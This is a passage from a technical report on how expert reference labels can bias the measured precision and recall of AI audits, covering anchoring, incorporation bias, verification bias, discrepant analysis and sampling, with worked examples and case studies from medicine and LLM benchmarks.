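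Experts who disagree about what counts as an error can rank two audits differently if the disputed flags come mainly from one audit. Suppose each audit raises 100 flags. Audit A finds 60 clear errors, and its other 40 flags are wrong. Audit B finds 50 clear errors and 25 trivial ones. An expert who ignores trivial errors puts A ahead, 60% to 50%. An expert who counts them puts B ahead, 75% to 60%. Both experts may be consistent, and a larger panel would only show which threshold more experts prefer.

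Small samples can also make rankings unreliable. Abel and Lyratzopoulos imagined 160 equally good hospitals, each with 13 reviewed deaths that had a 50% chance of being labeled preventable. By luck alone, the worst-ranked hospitals would appear to have 5.5 times as many preventable deaths as the best-ranked. Chance can also change the order of audits with similar true scores, even if the expert never makes a mistake.

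A stable ranking also doesn't show whether an audit is good enough to use. In the example with the strict and lenient experts, the better audit ranked first under both, but its precision was 46% according to one and 66% according to the other. Staff checking its flags would be wasting their time on more than half of them by the first expert's judgment, but on only about a third by the second's.

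## Reviewers who see the audit, the first review or retrieved sources

The strict and lenient experts in the last example judged the audits' flags alone, but real reviewers often have help, such as the original answer, the audit's flag and the reasons for it, or a web page that the audit also found. Any of these can lead the reviewer and the audit to the same mistake, and enough shared mistakes push measured precision and recall above their true values.

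*Anchoring* is people's tendency to favor an answer they have already seen. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" in a colleague's report before opening the scan is more likely to see pneumonia there. *Incorporation bias* is the distortion that results when the output being tested helps determine the reference label. Anchoring causes incorporation bias when a reviewer sees the audit's flag and leans toward it. The scoring procedure can also cause it without affecting anyone's judgment.

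*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (2025), a commentary by Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, criticizes a clear case of this in a study of AI for dog and cat X-rays. The study defined the correct reading of each finding as the majority opinion of its readers, including the AI. On average, fewer than six radiologists read each case, so the AI's vote could substantially affect the result. Suppose four radiologists and the AI vote on a finding so ambiguous that each radiologist is equally likely to call it normal or abnormal. The AI is in the majority whenever at least two of the four agree with it, which happens 69% of the time. If five radiologists voted without the AI, it would match their majority only 50% of the time.

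### Seeing the first review

The reviewer and the audit must both read a written report to check it. If the report gives a wrong dose in a confident, well-organized paragraph, both may accept the dose. The error is then labeled "no error", and the miss affects neither score.

Anchoring on the first review can also make the audit look worse. Suppose the reviewer in the running example approves a random 30% of the 1,000 records without checking them and checks the rest as before. The reviewer's recall falls from 70% to 49%, and the audit's measured precision falls from 46% to 32%, because more of its correct flags count as false alarms. Measured recall stays at about 65%, since the reviewer's correct flags and false alarms fall by the same proportion. Real reviewers, though, are probably more likely to approve a subtle error than an obvious one, and if the audit also misses subtle errors, its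 measured recall rises.

Evaluators can avoid this by having the expert redo the original task when it is short enough, as the physicians did when they recalculated scores for MedCalc-Bench. For a long report or a research paper, they can at least ask the expert to work out a few key facts from the source material before reading the first reviewer's comments on them.

### Seeing the audit's flags and reasons

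In a controlled experiment in 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. They made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion but only about 20% of those with a wrong one. The most experienced were less affected, at about 82% and 46%. The size of the effect may differ for reviewers judging an audit's flags, because these radiologists were reading scans.

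Suppose the reviewer in the running example upholds 30% of the audit's flags on trust and judges the others independently. Measured precision rises from 46% to 62%. That is close to the true value of 64%, but only because the reviewer's trust happens to offset their misses. Trust inflates measured precision more when the audit is less precise. At a prevalence of 1%, the audit's true precision is about 14%, and trust would raise the measured figure from 11% to 38%.

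Complete agreement between reviewers and a model can therefore be a warning sign. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 60 cases in which a majority vote among a model's plans for disaster response had picked a plan that did not match the reference. A language model labeled the type of mistake in each case and judged whether the plan was equivalent to the reference anyway. Three people then reviewed all 60 cases with the model's labels in view, and none changed any label. Chen and colleagues call this "LLM-assisted human review rather than independent blind annotation".

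A rough calculation supports their caution. If each reviewer had a 95% chance of independently agreeing with the model on any one case, the chance of 180 agreements in a row would be about 1 in 10,000. With a 99% chance, it would be about 16%. So either the cases were very clear or the reviewers deferred to the model.

A program that looks for harmless changes in the order of independent steps picked out the same three plans that the model had called equivalent, and none of the other 57, which supports that part of the result. The program does not check the types of mistake the model reported in the other plans, which were a wrong tool in 35 cases and a wrong connection between steps in 22.

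The radiology studies by Zhou et al. and Kim et al. have the same weakness, because their reviewers also saw model output before deciding.

### Searching for evidence

In *retrieval-assisted review*, the expert searches for documents, or receives some from a search tool, before giving a verdict. This lets the expert look up facts that are not in the item and that they don't remember, such as a current drug limit. A verdict that cites a page is also easier to check than one that rests on the expert's authority, because anyone can read the page and see whether it supports the verdict.

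The sources an expert may search affect how an audit's score should be interpreted. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an audit that compares the claims of AI research systems with the evidence behind them. Human reviewers rechecked 20 selected records and kept the audit's label on 14 of them (70%). However, they could look for evidence beyond the documents given to the audit. In one case, the audit had labeled a claim as having drifted from its evidence, but the reviewers judged the claim supported after clarifying what a citation covered. The paper warns that the 70% does not measure agreement between assessors with identical information. Reviewers can overturn a label because the audit misread its documents or because it lacked a relevant one.

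*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looked for claims in biology papers that other papers contradicted. Experts checked its findings using only the passages the program had considered. This is a fair test of whether the program read those passages correctly, but a weaker test of whether the claims are wrong, because the experts could not consider a later paper that settled the question in a claim's favor unless the program had found it.

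#### When the search finds nothing useful

A search that finds no evidence of an error doesn't show that the item is correct. The audit in *Making AI Scientists Auditable* had a fixed budget and marked some records "unverifiable". For XCIENTIST, one of the AI systems in the study, a wider search of 26 such records found that 22 were supported and one had drifted from its evidence, and it left three unresolved. For the other systems, 14% to 31% of the unverifiable records had drifted. Counting "unverifiable" as an error would therefore have been wrong for at least 22 of XCIENTIST's records, while counting it as "no error" would have missed many real errors in the other systems' work. The reference needs a third label for such items, or a rule that sends them to a wider search.

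Search tools can also return plenty of text that lacks the necessary facts. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, audited a benchmark of questions about Mexican financial regulation. For 135 questions, the search tool had returned at least one passage similar enough to count as evidence, but for 35 of these, the passages lacked some or all of the facts needed for the answer. For several questions about interest rates, the tool had retrieved official notices from the wrong date. Earlier, the developers had changed the search so that it returned passages for 44 of 50 questions instead of 25, but the number of questions with the necessary facts changed by only one.

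An irrelevant passage can be worse than none if it makes a wrong answer look sourced. On the 35 questions, 38% of the labeled model answers cited the passages as support for something they did not contain. A program assigned those labels and no person has checked them, so the figure is rough. An expert who relies on a search assistant's summary without opening the page could easily adopt the same kind of mistake.

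Hu and colleagues had software agents do the audit and required them to quote the passage for every fact they said it contained. A program then confirmed that each quotation appeared in the text. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it can't confirm that a quoted sentence is still in force, or that a fact is absent, since there is then nothing to quote. The agents had also seen the tested models' answers and scores. Two models had both failed 16 questions, and the agents attributed the failures on all 16 to defects in the benchmark rather than to the models. That may be right, but an agent that sees two models agree on an answer that differs from the key might be too quick to conclude that the key is wrong. Hu and colleagues list this lack of blinding as a limitation.

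#### When both find the same outdated page

The audit and the reviewer can both rely on the same outdated source. Until 2016, the US label for the diabetes drug metformin ruled it out for men with a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, a sign of weak kidneys. The current label uses an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood and rules the drug out only when that estimate is below 30.

Suppose a discharge summary tells a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.6 to keep taking metformin. His estimated filtration rate is about 49, so the instruction is acceptable under the current drug label. The audit searches for the drug's limits, finds a page with the old rule and flags the instruction as an error. The second reviewer, who hasn't seen the flag, runs a similar search, finds the same page and also labels the instruction an error. The blinding worked as intended, but the reference label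 is wrong and the audit's flag is counted as correct. Another audit that used the current rule would be counted as missing an error.

Adding reviewers who use the same search tool would not help much. If an expert's search assistant runs on the same model as the audit, both may also misread a page in the same way, even if it is current. A reviewer who remembers the new rule, or who starts from the regulator's site, is more likely to catch the mistake.

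In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the answer key for one question gave a superseded amount from a tax annex, while the retrieved statute had the current one. All four models that had answered the question by then gave the current amount and lost the point.

Evaluators can at least measure how often the reviewer and the audit rely on the same sources. If both record the pages they used, with dates, an evaluator can count the upheld flags for which they used the same page and have someone check whether each of those pages is still valid.

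### Two checks of Humanity's Last Exam

Disputes over Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields, show the effect of different ways of reviewing. Experts reviewed the questions before release, but they did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Some wrong answers were therefore likely to get through.

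In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI for science and produced Skarlinski and colleagues' program, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature. It combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

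The benchmark's team later had several experts review its questions in biology, chemistry and health, and the question writers could respond to objections. The rate of expert disagreement with the answers was about 18%, and the team estimated a rate of 15.4% for the whole public set.

The 15.4% covers every subject, so the fair comparison is between 29% and 18%. Most of that gap may come from how the reviewers' opinions were combined. Phan, Gatti and colleagues calculate that their rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as disputed, which accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points.

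Other differences could explain the remaining four points. FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as incorrect ones, and the team's subset also included health questions. FutureHouse also relied on published literature, which may not cover what a researcher knows from the laboratory. If a question depends on such knowledge, a literature search can miss support for a correct answer or find a paper that seems to contradict it.

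The authors' right of reply can move the rate in either direction. An author may know of an old paper that resolves the objection, and so correct a false alarm. But the author is also the first reviewer and has a reason to defend the answer, and a confident author can talk a reviewer out of a valid objection. The 29% could therefore be too high and the 18% too low. The 29% measures conflict with the literature and the 18% measures disagreement among experts, so neither is simply the benchmark's error rate.

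Later checks leave little doubt that the benchmark has many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics questions and found that 16 of the benchmark's answers were incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions could concern an unclear question or a flawed explanation rather than a wrong answer.

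As part of their check, Zhai and colleagues also had several models try each question eight times, and experts considered how often the results matched the official answer. In the revision stage, models could suggest repairs, but experts made the final decision. When Zhai and colleagues then tested eight models on the revised benchmark, scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong.

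Correcting a bad answer key should raise the scores of good models, but incorporation bias could also raise them if the models' attempts nudged the experts toward the models' answers. The increase alone can't distinguish the two. Comparing models that had helped with the check against unrelated ones would give some idea of how much comes from each, though unrelated models can also share mistakes.

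### A blind verdict first, an informed one second

The simplest way to avoid incorporation bias is to finish the reference before the audit runs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this specifically to avoid that bias in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*. Two senior physicians at each of three hospitals independently labeled the errors in ultrasound reports, seeing only the anonymized reports and the definitions of the error types. They discussed any disagreements, and a third senior physician decided if they could not agree. The researchers tested the models only after this process was complete.

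This kept the models from influencing the labels, but it couldn't correct for how the reports had been selected. The reports with errors came from the hospitals' quality-control records, and each had exactly one error of a predefined type. The reference therefore covers the kinds of errors already found through quality control.

Blinding also has a drawback, because the audit's reasons may contain evidence that the reviewer needs. In Cecil and Freedman's study, a fully blinded review would have kept the mistaken verdict of the expert who later wrote "I was initially wrong", and would have counted GPT-5's correct flag as a false alarm. The better an audit is at finding what experts overlook, the more a blind reference underrates it.

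Evaluators can use this evidence and still keep the blind judgment. The reviewer first records a verdict and the reasons for it without seeing the audit's output. After the evaluator locks that verdict, the reviewer sees the flag and the evidence, then records an informed verdict and the reason for any change. The evaluator reports the audit's scores against both verdicts.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* (Nechaev, Kashtanova and colleagues, 2025), two senior radiologists looked for 16 kinds of abnormality in 229 CT scans without seeing the AI's output or the readings of four other radiologists. The same two experts later looked at the scans again alongside the AI's output to classify its mistakes, but Nechaev and colleagues kept this second look out of the reference. Measured against the blind reference, the AI made 423 mistakes in 3,664 judgments,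 262 of them false alarms. If the second look convinced the experts that some of those false alarms were real findings, the main scores would not show it, but a second set of scores based on that look would.

The audit will usually score higher against the informed review than against the blind one, partly because the reviewer has learned something and partly because seeing the audit's output gives the reviewer reasons to accept its flags and to doubt errors it did not flag. Nothing in the procedure makes the reviewer more likely to disagree with the audit. The informed scores are therefore not automatically better, and the changes between the two verdicts should be checked. A change is probably a correction if it cites a calculation or a current document, but it may be deference if no new fact supports it. Another expert who doesn't know where the two verdicts came from can decide the unsupported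 changes.

Evaluators could also use Dratsch and colleagues' method to measure deference directly, by adding sham flags with plausible reasons to items known to be correct. If a reviewer who had passed these items blind then accepted 15% of the sham flags, a similar share of the real changes might also be due to deference.

*FactReview* (2026), a paper on a system that checks claims in research papers, used a form of the two-stage method. Ten graduate students listed the claims in papers from their own fields and judged how well the evidence supported each one, before seeing the system's output. The researchers then pooled the students' and the system's claims, removed duplicates, and had the combined list adjudicated without showing which claims came from whom. The students had found 68.3% of the claims on that list on average, and the system had found 88.1%. The students also accepted 72.6%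 of the extra claims the system had found. Because the students had already recorded their own lists, the researchers could distinguish the claims each student had found alone from those the student accepted only after the system had pointed them out.

#### The OWASP gold set

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) shows what evaluators need to publish for the two verdicts to be useful. OWASP, a software security organization, has experts rank the main security risks of applications built on language models. In this analysis for OWASP, Lambros and Wilson compared the experts' ranking with thousands of reported incidents. Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories or marked them as fitting none. To measure the models' accuracy, one author reviewed 1,200 incidents. He labeled each one from its text alone,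 then revealed the three models' votes and made a final decision.

His blind label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and his final label differed from it on 553 of the 1,200 incidents (46%). Seeing the votes may have pulled him toward the models. If both figures covered all 1,200 incidents, the blind labels would have differed on about 900, and he would have moved to the models' answer on at least 347.

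But the paper does not report how many incidents the 0.75 was calculated on. The published file has a blind label, a consensus and a final label for each of the 1,200 incidents, but the rate may exclude some of them, such as those on which the three models gave three different answers. The paper also does not report how many labels the author changed. Until someone compares the labels incident by incident, the gap between 75% and 46% is not evidence of anchoring.

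Even a confirmed shift toward the models could be partly a correction. Many of the categories overlap. For example, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits at least three. The author may have seen a model's choice and realized it fitted the definitions better than his own.

The choice between blind and final labels could still matter a great deal. If both rates cover the same incidents, the models' consensus matches 25% of the blind labels and 54% of the final ones. Lambros and Wilson used the final labels as the truth and later scored four models against them. Three of the four, apparently the models whose votes the author had seen, had a balanced accuracy (the average of the recall in each category) of 0.711 to 0.744. The fourth, Mistral Large, scored lowest, at 0.691. Incorporation bias would produce this pattern, but Mistral Large may simply be worse at the task. Scoring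 all four against the blind labels, which the published file makes possible, would help to distinguish these explanations.

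## Checking only the flagged or disputed items

Blinding can't help with items that the reviewer never reads. When an expert checks only flagged or disputed items, every other item keeps its label by default, as did the 900 or more sections that no adjudicator read in Cecil and Freedman's study. The scores are then right only if the reviewed items are representative of the rest, and items chosen because of the audit's verdict usually aren't.

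### Precision without recall

Many dataset audits have this limit. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, built a dataset of weaknesses in research papers that later papers tried to fix. A language model accepted or rejected each candidate entry, and two annotators found that 87% of a sample of 400 accepted entries were valid. This measures the precision of the acceptance step, but not how many valid entries the model rejected. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes a similar check of a registry that records which documents changed others. Annotators confirmed 25 of 34 randomly chosen links. They did not look for links missing from the registry, so the paper doesn't estimate how many there are.

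The unflagged items can contain most of the errors. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages in a benchmark of scanned documents. Confident learning, an automated method that looks for labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6%. It found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong labels, so an expert who checked only the items it flagged would have missed at least three quarters of them.

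### Verification bias and how to correct it

Some evaluators also check unflagged items, but a smaller share of them than of flagged items. This causes *verification bias*, a distortion that arises when an item's chance of review depends on the audit's verdict. It is an old problem in medicine, where patients with a suspicious result are more likely to get the definitive test.

Suppose an expert who never makes a mistake reads all 125 flagged records in the running example and a random 175 of the 875 unflagged ones. The expert upholds 80 of the flags and finds 4 errors that the audit missed.

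| | Wrong | Correct | Reviewed | All records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the audit | 80 | 45 | 125 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 171 | 175 | 875 |

If the evaluator uses only the 300 reviewed records, recall is 80 out of 84, or 95%, and specificity is 171 out of 216, or 79%. The true values are 80% for recall and 95% for specificity. Precision is still correct at 64%. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values, which include precision, stay unbiased if selection depends only on the test's result.

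The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that weights each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection. The expert read every flagged record, so each counts once. An unflagged record had a one-in-five chance of being reviewed, so each one reviewed counts five times. The 4 missed errors become 20 and the 171 correct records become 855, which restores the true recall and specificity.

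*Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* gives the same correction as a formula. With $V=1$ for items that the expert reviewed, and this report's symbols for the audit's verdict and the reference label, it is

$$\text{recall} = \frac{P(A=1)\,P(R=1 \mid A=1, V=1)}{P(A=1)\,P(R=1 \mid A=1, V=1) + P(A=0)\,P(R=1 \mid A=0, V=1)}$$

In the example, recall is (0.125 × 0.64) / (0.125 × 0.64 + 0.875 × 4/175), or 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. The 4/175 is the error rate among reviewed items that the audit did not flag. An evaluator who checked only flagged items has no estimate of this rate, so no reweighting can recover recall.

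The corrected figure can also be imprecise, since the estimate of 20 missed errors is based on only 4. The 95% confidence interval is about 8 to 50 missed errors, which corresponds to a recall between 61% and 91%.

The correction also requires that every factor that influenced the selection was recorded. If the expert had picked the 175 most suspicious-looking records and found 10 of the 20 errors, the weighting would count those 10 as 50, and the estimated recall would drop to 62%. Evaluators who record what they selected on can calculate separate weights for each group, such as long and short reports. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes this method for a breast cancer test, with the patients' scans and clinical information as the recorded factors.

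Selection is more complicated when several audits are compared, because an expert may read a record if any of them flagged it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to three screening tests for prostate cancer. A comparison of audits would need a separate weight for each combination of verdicts.

None of these corrections fixes the expert's own mistakes. If the reviewer from the running example replaced the perfect expert, the corrected recall would be about 65%, the same as if that reviewer had read all 1,000 records.

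### Reopening the disagreements

Another way to save expert time is to send a case to a further judge only when two earlier verdicts differ. Diagnostic researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes the usual procedure, in which a laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then uses a confirmatory test wherever the two disagree. In an audit, the second reviewer's verdict serves as the comparison test and an arbiter's verdict as the confirmatory test.

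In the running example, the reviewer finds 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct records. The reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the audit's. The 1,000 records then divide as follows.

| | Really wrong | Really correct | Reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 56 | 1 | "Error", without a further check |
| Only the audit flags | 24 | 44 | The arbiter decides |
| Only the reviewer flags | 14 | 17 | The arbiter decides |
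| Neither flags | 6 | 838 | "No error", without a further check |

The arbiter reads 99 records instead of 1,000. Suppose the arbiter is always right. The final reference then lists 57 + 24 + 14 = 95 errors, and the audit flagged 81 of them, so its measured recall is about 85%, while its true recall is 80%. The 6 errors that both parties missed never reach the arbiter. The one shared false alarm counts as a correct flag, so measured precision is 81 out of 125, or 65%, only slightly above the true 64%.

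Shared false alarms matter little here, and without them the measured recall would be

$$\frac{r_A}{1-(1-r_A)(1-r_R)}$$

The denominator is the share of errors that at least one party found, here 94%. If the two parties tend to overlook the same errors, this share shrinks and the bias grows. If the reviewer had missed all 20 errors that the audit missed, the audit's measured recall would be 100%, even with a perfect arbiter.

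Hadgu (1996) made this objection in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*. Researchers had used the method to evaluate new DNA tests for chlamydia, and Hadgu pointed out that the method overstated the tests' sensitivity and specificity, even when a perfect test settled the disagreements. The epidemiologist William Miller also criticized the method in a 1998 paper subtitled "When Two Wrongs Do Not Make a Right".

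#### Why the audit's scores cannot fall

With only two possible labels, changing the label of a disputed record always means adopting the audit's verdict. Suppose the evaluator reopens only the audit's apparent false alarms. Let $a$ be the number of records that both parties flag, $b$ the number that only the audit flags and $c$ the number that only the reviewer flags. If the arbiter upholds $k$ of the $b$ flags, then

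$$\text{precision: } \frac{a}{a+b} \to \frac{a+k}{a+b} \qquad \text{recall: } \frac{a}{a+c} \to \frac{a+k}{a+k+c}$$

Neither score can fall for any value of $k$, and even deciding by coin toss would raise both. Reopening the records that only the reviewer flagged can't lower the scores either, because each change removes an apparent miss. Only a review of the records on which the audit and the reviewer agree could lower them.

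| Who decides the disputed records | Wrong reference labels | Measured precision | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the reviewer's labels stand) | 48 | 46% | 65% |
| A coin toss, on the audit's 68 apparent false alarms | 58 | 73% | 75% |
| A perfect arbiter, on the same 68 records | 24 | 65% | 72% |
| A perfect arbiter, on all 99 disputed records | 7 | 65% | 85% |
| True values | 0 | 64% | 80% |

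The coin toss raises the audit's scores even though it makes the reference labels worse, so a rise in scores after arbitration is not evidence that the arbiter judged well.

Laboratories still use this method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports further tests on 62 discrepant results. In one case, the comparison test had found *E. coli* but the panel had not. A third test was also negative, so the panel's result was counted as a correct negative instead of a miss. After these tests, the panel's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3%, although 34 of the discrepancies remained unresolved.

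*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also investigated discrepant results, but it reported the findings separately and did not recalculate the panel's scores. That is the better practice, because readers learn why the tests disagreed and the main scores are not adjusted in only one direction.

### Human labels that models reopened

Evaluations of language models increasingly use the same procedure to correct human labels, with the models' disagreement as the trigger.

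#### The "platinum standard"

One group of researchers tested eight small language models on 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials. The models classified whether each trial tested a drug and extracted the number of patients. Two people had done both tasks independently, and a third had settled their disagreements. If at least four models gave the same answer that differed from this human "gold standard", a fourth reviewer reconsidered the label. The researchers called the result a "platinum standard".

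The fourth reviewer reopened 88 drug labels and changed 38, all but one from "drug" to "not a drug". They also reopened 45 labels for the number of patients and changed 18. The reviewer wasn't blinded and could read the models' justifications, which may have made the models' answers more persuasive. But the reviewer kept the human answer in more than half of the cases, so they didn't simply defer to the models. The first two people had also disagreed on most of the reopened cases, which suggests these cases were hard.

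The selection favors the models because the same eight models triggered the review and were then scored against the revised labels. The human gold standard was 96.3% accurate on the drug question when measured against the revised labels, assuming that all 932 labels nobody reopened were right. If 2% of those were wrong, the humans' accuracy would be about 94%, and models that gave the same wrong answers would also score lower.

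The researchers also tried accepting an answer only if at least four of the five models gave it. These answers were typically 97.8% accurate, but they covered only about 87% of the abstracts, presumably the easier ones. The human figure covers all the abstracts, which also makes the comparison favor the models.

#### Ten unanimous runs

In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested four models by having them decide which of 790 references belonged in a Cochrane review of stem-cell treatment after a heart attack. Two trained reviewers made the final decision on any label that all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or all ten runs of GPT-5, contradicted. They could see both the original label and the models' unanimous verdict. They changed five labels, all from "include" to "exclude".

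The change reduced the number of references labeled "include" from 98 to 93. When the models received 100 references at a time, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100% recall against the revised labels. If it had excluded all five disputed references in those runs, its recall against the original labels would have been about 95%. The other two models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not trigger a review, so the procedure may also have favored the larger models.

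Fagerberg and colleagues defend the changes. They think the Cochrane authors had kept every publication connected with an included trial, such as protocols and substudies, and they wanted to score the models against the exact eligibility criteria. The aim is reasonable, but they instructed the models to include protocols and many secondary analyses of eligible trials, so their explanation doesn't fully justify excluding the five.

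#### otto-SR

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, a program that uses language models to find studies for a systematic review and extract their data. The parts of the test differed in how they treated the original human work.

For screening, the reference was the original reviews' decisions on 32,357 citations after full-text reading. otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for human researchers. Mistakes in the original decisions would affect these figures, but because none of the decisions were rechecked, selective correction could not have favored otto-SR.

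The data extraction test covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies. Blinded adjudicators reviewed the original reviews' extractions to create the reference, against which otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the human researchers 79.7%. Despite the blinding, the scores could be biased if the adjudicators rechecked only the points on which otto-SR and the original review differed, because their corrections could then raise the program's score but never lower it. Discrepant analysis is not a concern if they rechecked every data point.

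Finally, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes an attempt to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews with a program called otto-SR. Two people checked every discrepancy. The program found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Adding its output, after human checks, made results statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. The extra studies are useful whatever the program's recall, but studies that both the program and the original authors missed would still be missing.

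#### Better labels and biased scores

Revised labels can be much more accurate than the originals even if they bias the evaluation. In the running example, the reviewer's labels were wrong on 48 records, and a perfect arbiter who saw only the disputes reduced this to 7. Even an arbiter with the same error rates as the reviewer would leave only about 20 wrong labels if all three parties' mistakes were unrelated. The perfect arbiter also brought the measured recall closer to the true value, from 15 points too low to 5 points too high.

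Checking only the flagged or disputed items is a good way to clean a dataset, and anyone training a model or updating a medical review should probably use the revised labels. It is less suitable for comparing the audit with the people whose labels it challenged, or with another audit that had no chance to challenge any labels. Reporting scores against both the original and the revised labels can make such comparisons fairer.

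### Adding a random sample of undisputed items

To find errors that neither party flagged, the expert also has to read some items that nobody disputes. In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) did this before using a language model to audit thousands of records about the chemical recycling of PET plastic. They ran the model and a simpler matching program on 296 test records. Both flagged 12 records, both accepted 233, and they disagreed on the other 51. People reviewed all 63 records that at least one of the two had flagged and a random 49 of the 233 that both had accepted.

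All 49 were correct. The human verdict matched the language model's on 96 of the 112 reviewed records, or 86%, but this figure gives too much weight to the disputed records. Weighting each of the 49 to represent almost five accepted records gives an estimated agreement of about 95% across all 296.

The reviewers sided with the language model on 43 of the 51 disputed records. By subtraction, they upheld only 4 of the 12 records that both programs had flagged. The other eight were false alarms by both programs, and reviewing only the disagreements would have left these errors in the reference. Even so, bin Javaid and colleagues recommend that people review only the disagreements. Their results support checking shared flags too, especially since there were only 12.

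Weighting can also lower an estimated error rate. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which two rounds of language-model checks agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who saw neither the labels nor the models' reports rechecked 90 of these tasks, a sample chosen to include many that the audit had marked as inconsistent. Their review changed 2 labels, or 2.2%. Both were in a category of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had rechecked 25. Weighting each category by its size gives an estimate of about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400, or 0.85%.

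A random sample can also show how much an audit misses. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), experts reviewed reference answers from a benchmark that asks models to turn questions into database queries, without knowing which answers an AI check had flagged as suspect. They found defects in 40 of the 73 flagged answers, and in 8 of 40 sampled from a group of 130 that the AI had examined and passed. At that rate, the whole group would contain about 26 defects, so the AI check had flagged roughly 40 of 66 defects, or 61%. Any defects among the benchmark's other questions would lower this share.

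Evaluators can avoid selection entirely by drawing the sample before they look at any verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) did so with 300 of the 1,192 numbers that AI writing agents had added or changed in draft papers. But most of the work then goes into checking correct items. Two models audited all 300 numbers and agreed on an error in only about 4% of them, too few to estimate a checker's recall precisely.

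#### What zero errors can show

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't mean there are none in the rest. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, had a language model audit 1,530 items in a benchmark built from people's conversations with AI companions. The model flagged 443. They read 119 of the unflagged items by hand, found no defects, and concluded that the miss rate was at most about 2.5%.

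This bound is the highest defect rate that is still reasonably plausible after a sample turns up no defects. If a share $m$ of the unflagged items is defective, the chance of finding none in 119 random picks is $(1-m)^{119}$. At $m$ = 2.5%, that chance is about 5%, the usual cutoff. For a sample of $n$ items with no defects, the bound is roughly $3/n$. The calculation assumes a random sample, and Behnam and colleagues don't mention random selection when they describe the check.

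The 2.5% is also a share of the unflagged items, not of the defects. Behnam and colleagues' audit left 1,087 items unflagged, so the bound allows about 27 missed defects. Hand checks confirmed between half and three quarters of the flags, depending on the type of item, which suggests at least 220 real defects among the 443 flags. Even if the audit missed another 27, its recall would be about 89%.

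The same bound permits a much lower recall when errors are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the audit in the running example finds 8 of the 10 errors and leaves about 942 records unflagged. If the expert read 119 of these and found no errors, that would still be consistent with about 24 missed errors, which would mean a recall of only 25%. To rule out three or more missed errors with the same confidence, the expert would have to read about 600 of the 942 and find no errors.

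In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI programs that write clinical notes, a panel dismissed some possible omissions from the notes, and a model then reviewed a sample of these dismissals. In a pilot check of 15, none had been dismissed because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A later check found 10 such cases in 40. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because 0 in 15 is compatible with any rate up to about 18%, and 10 in 40 with rates down to about 13%.

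All these bounds assume that the expert checking the sample recognizes every error in it. If the expert recognizes only 70% of errors and finds none in a sample of 119, the upper bound on the error rate among the unflagged items is about 3.6%, not 2.5%.

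## Several independent reviewers and adjudication

A colleague who checks the same items may catch some of the errors that one expert overlooks. But the evaluator then has two or more verdicts on each item and needs a rule for turning them into one reference label. Four rules are common:

- *Any one flags.* The label is "error" if at least one reviewer flags the item.
- *Majority vote.* The label is "error" if more than half of the reviewers flag it.
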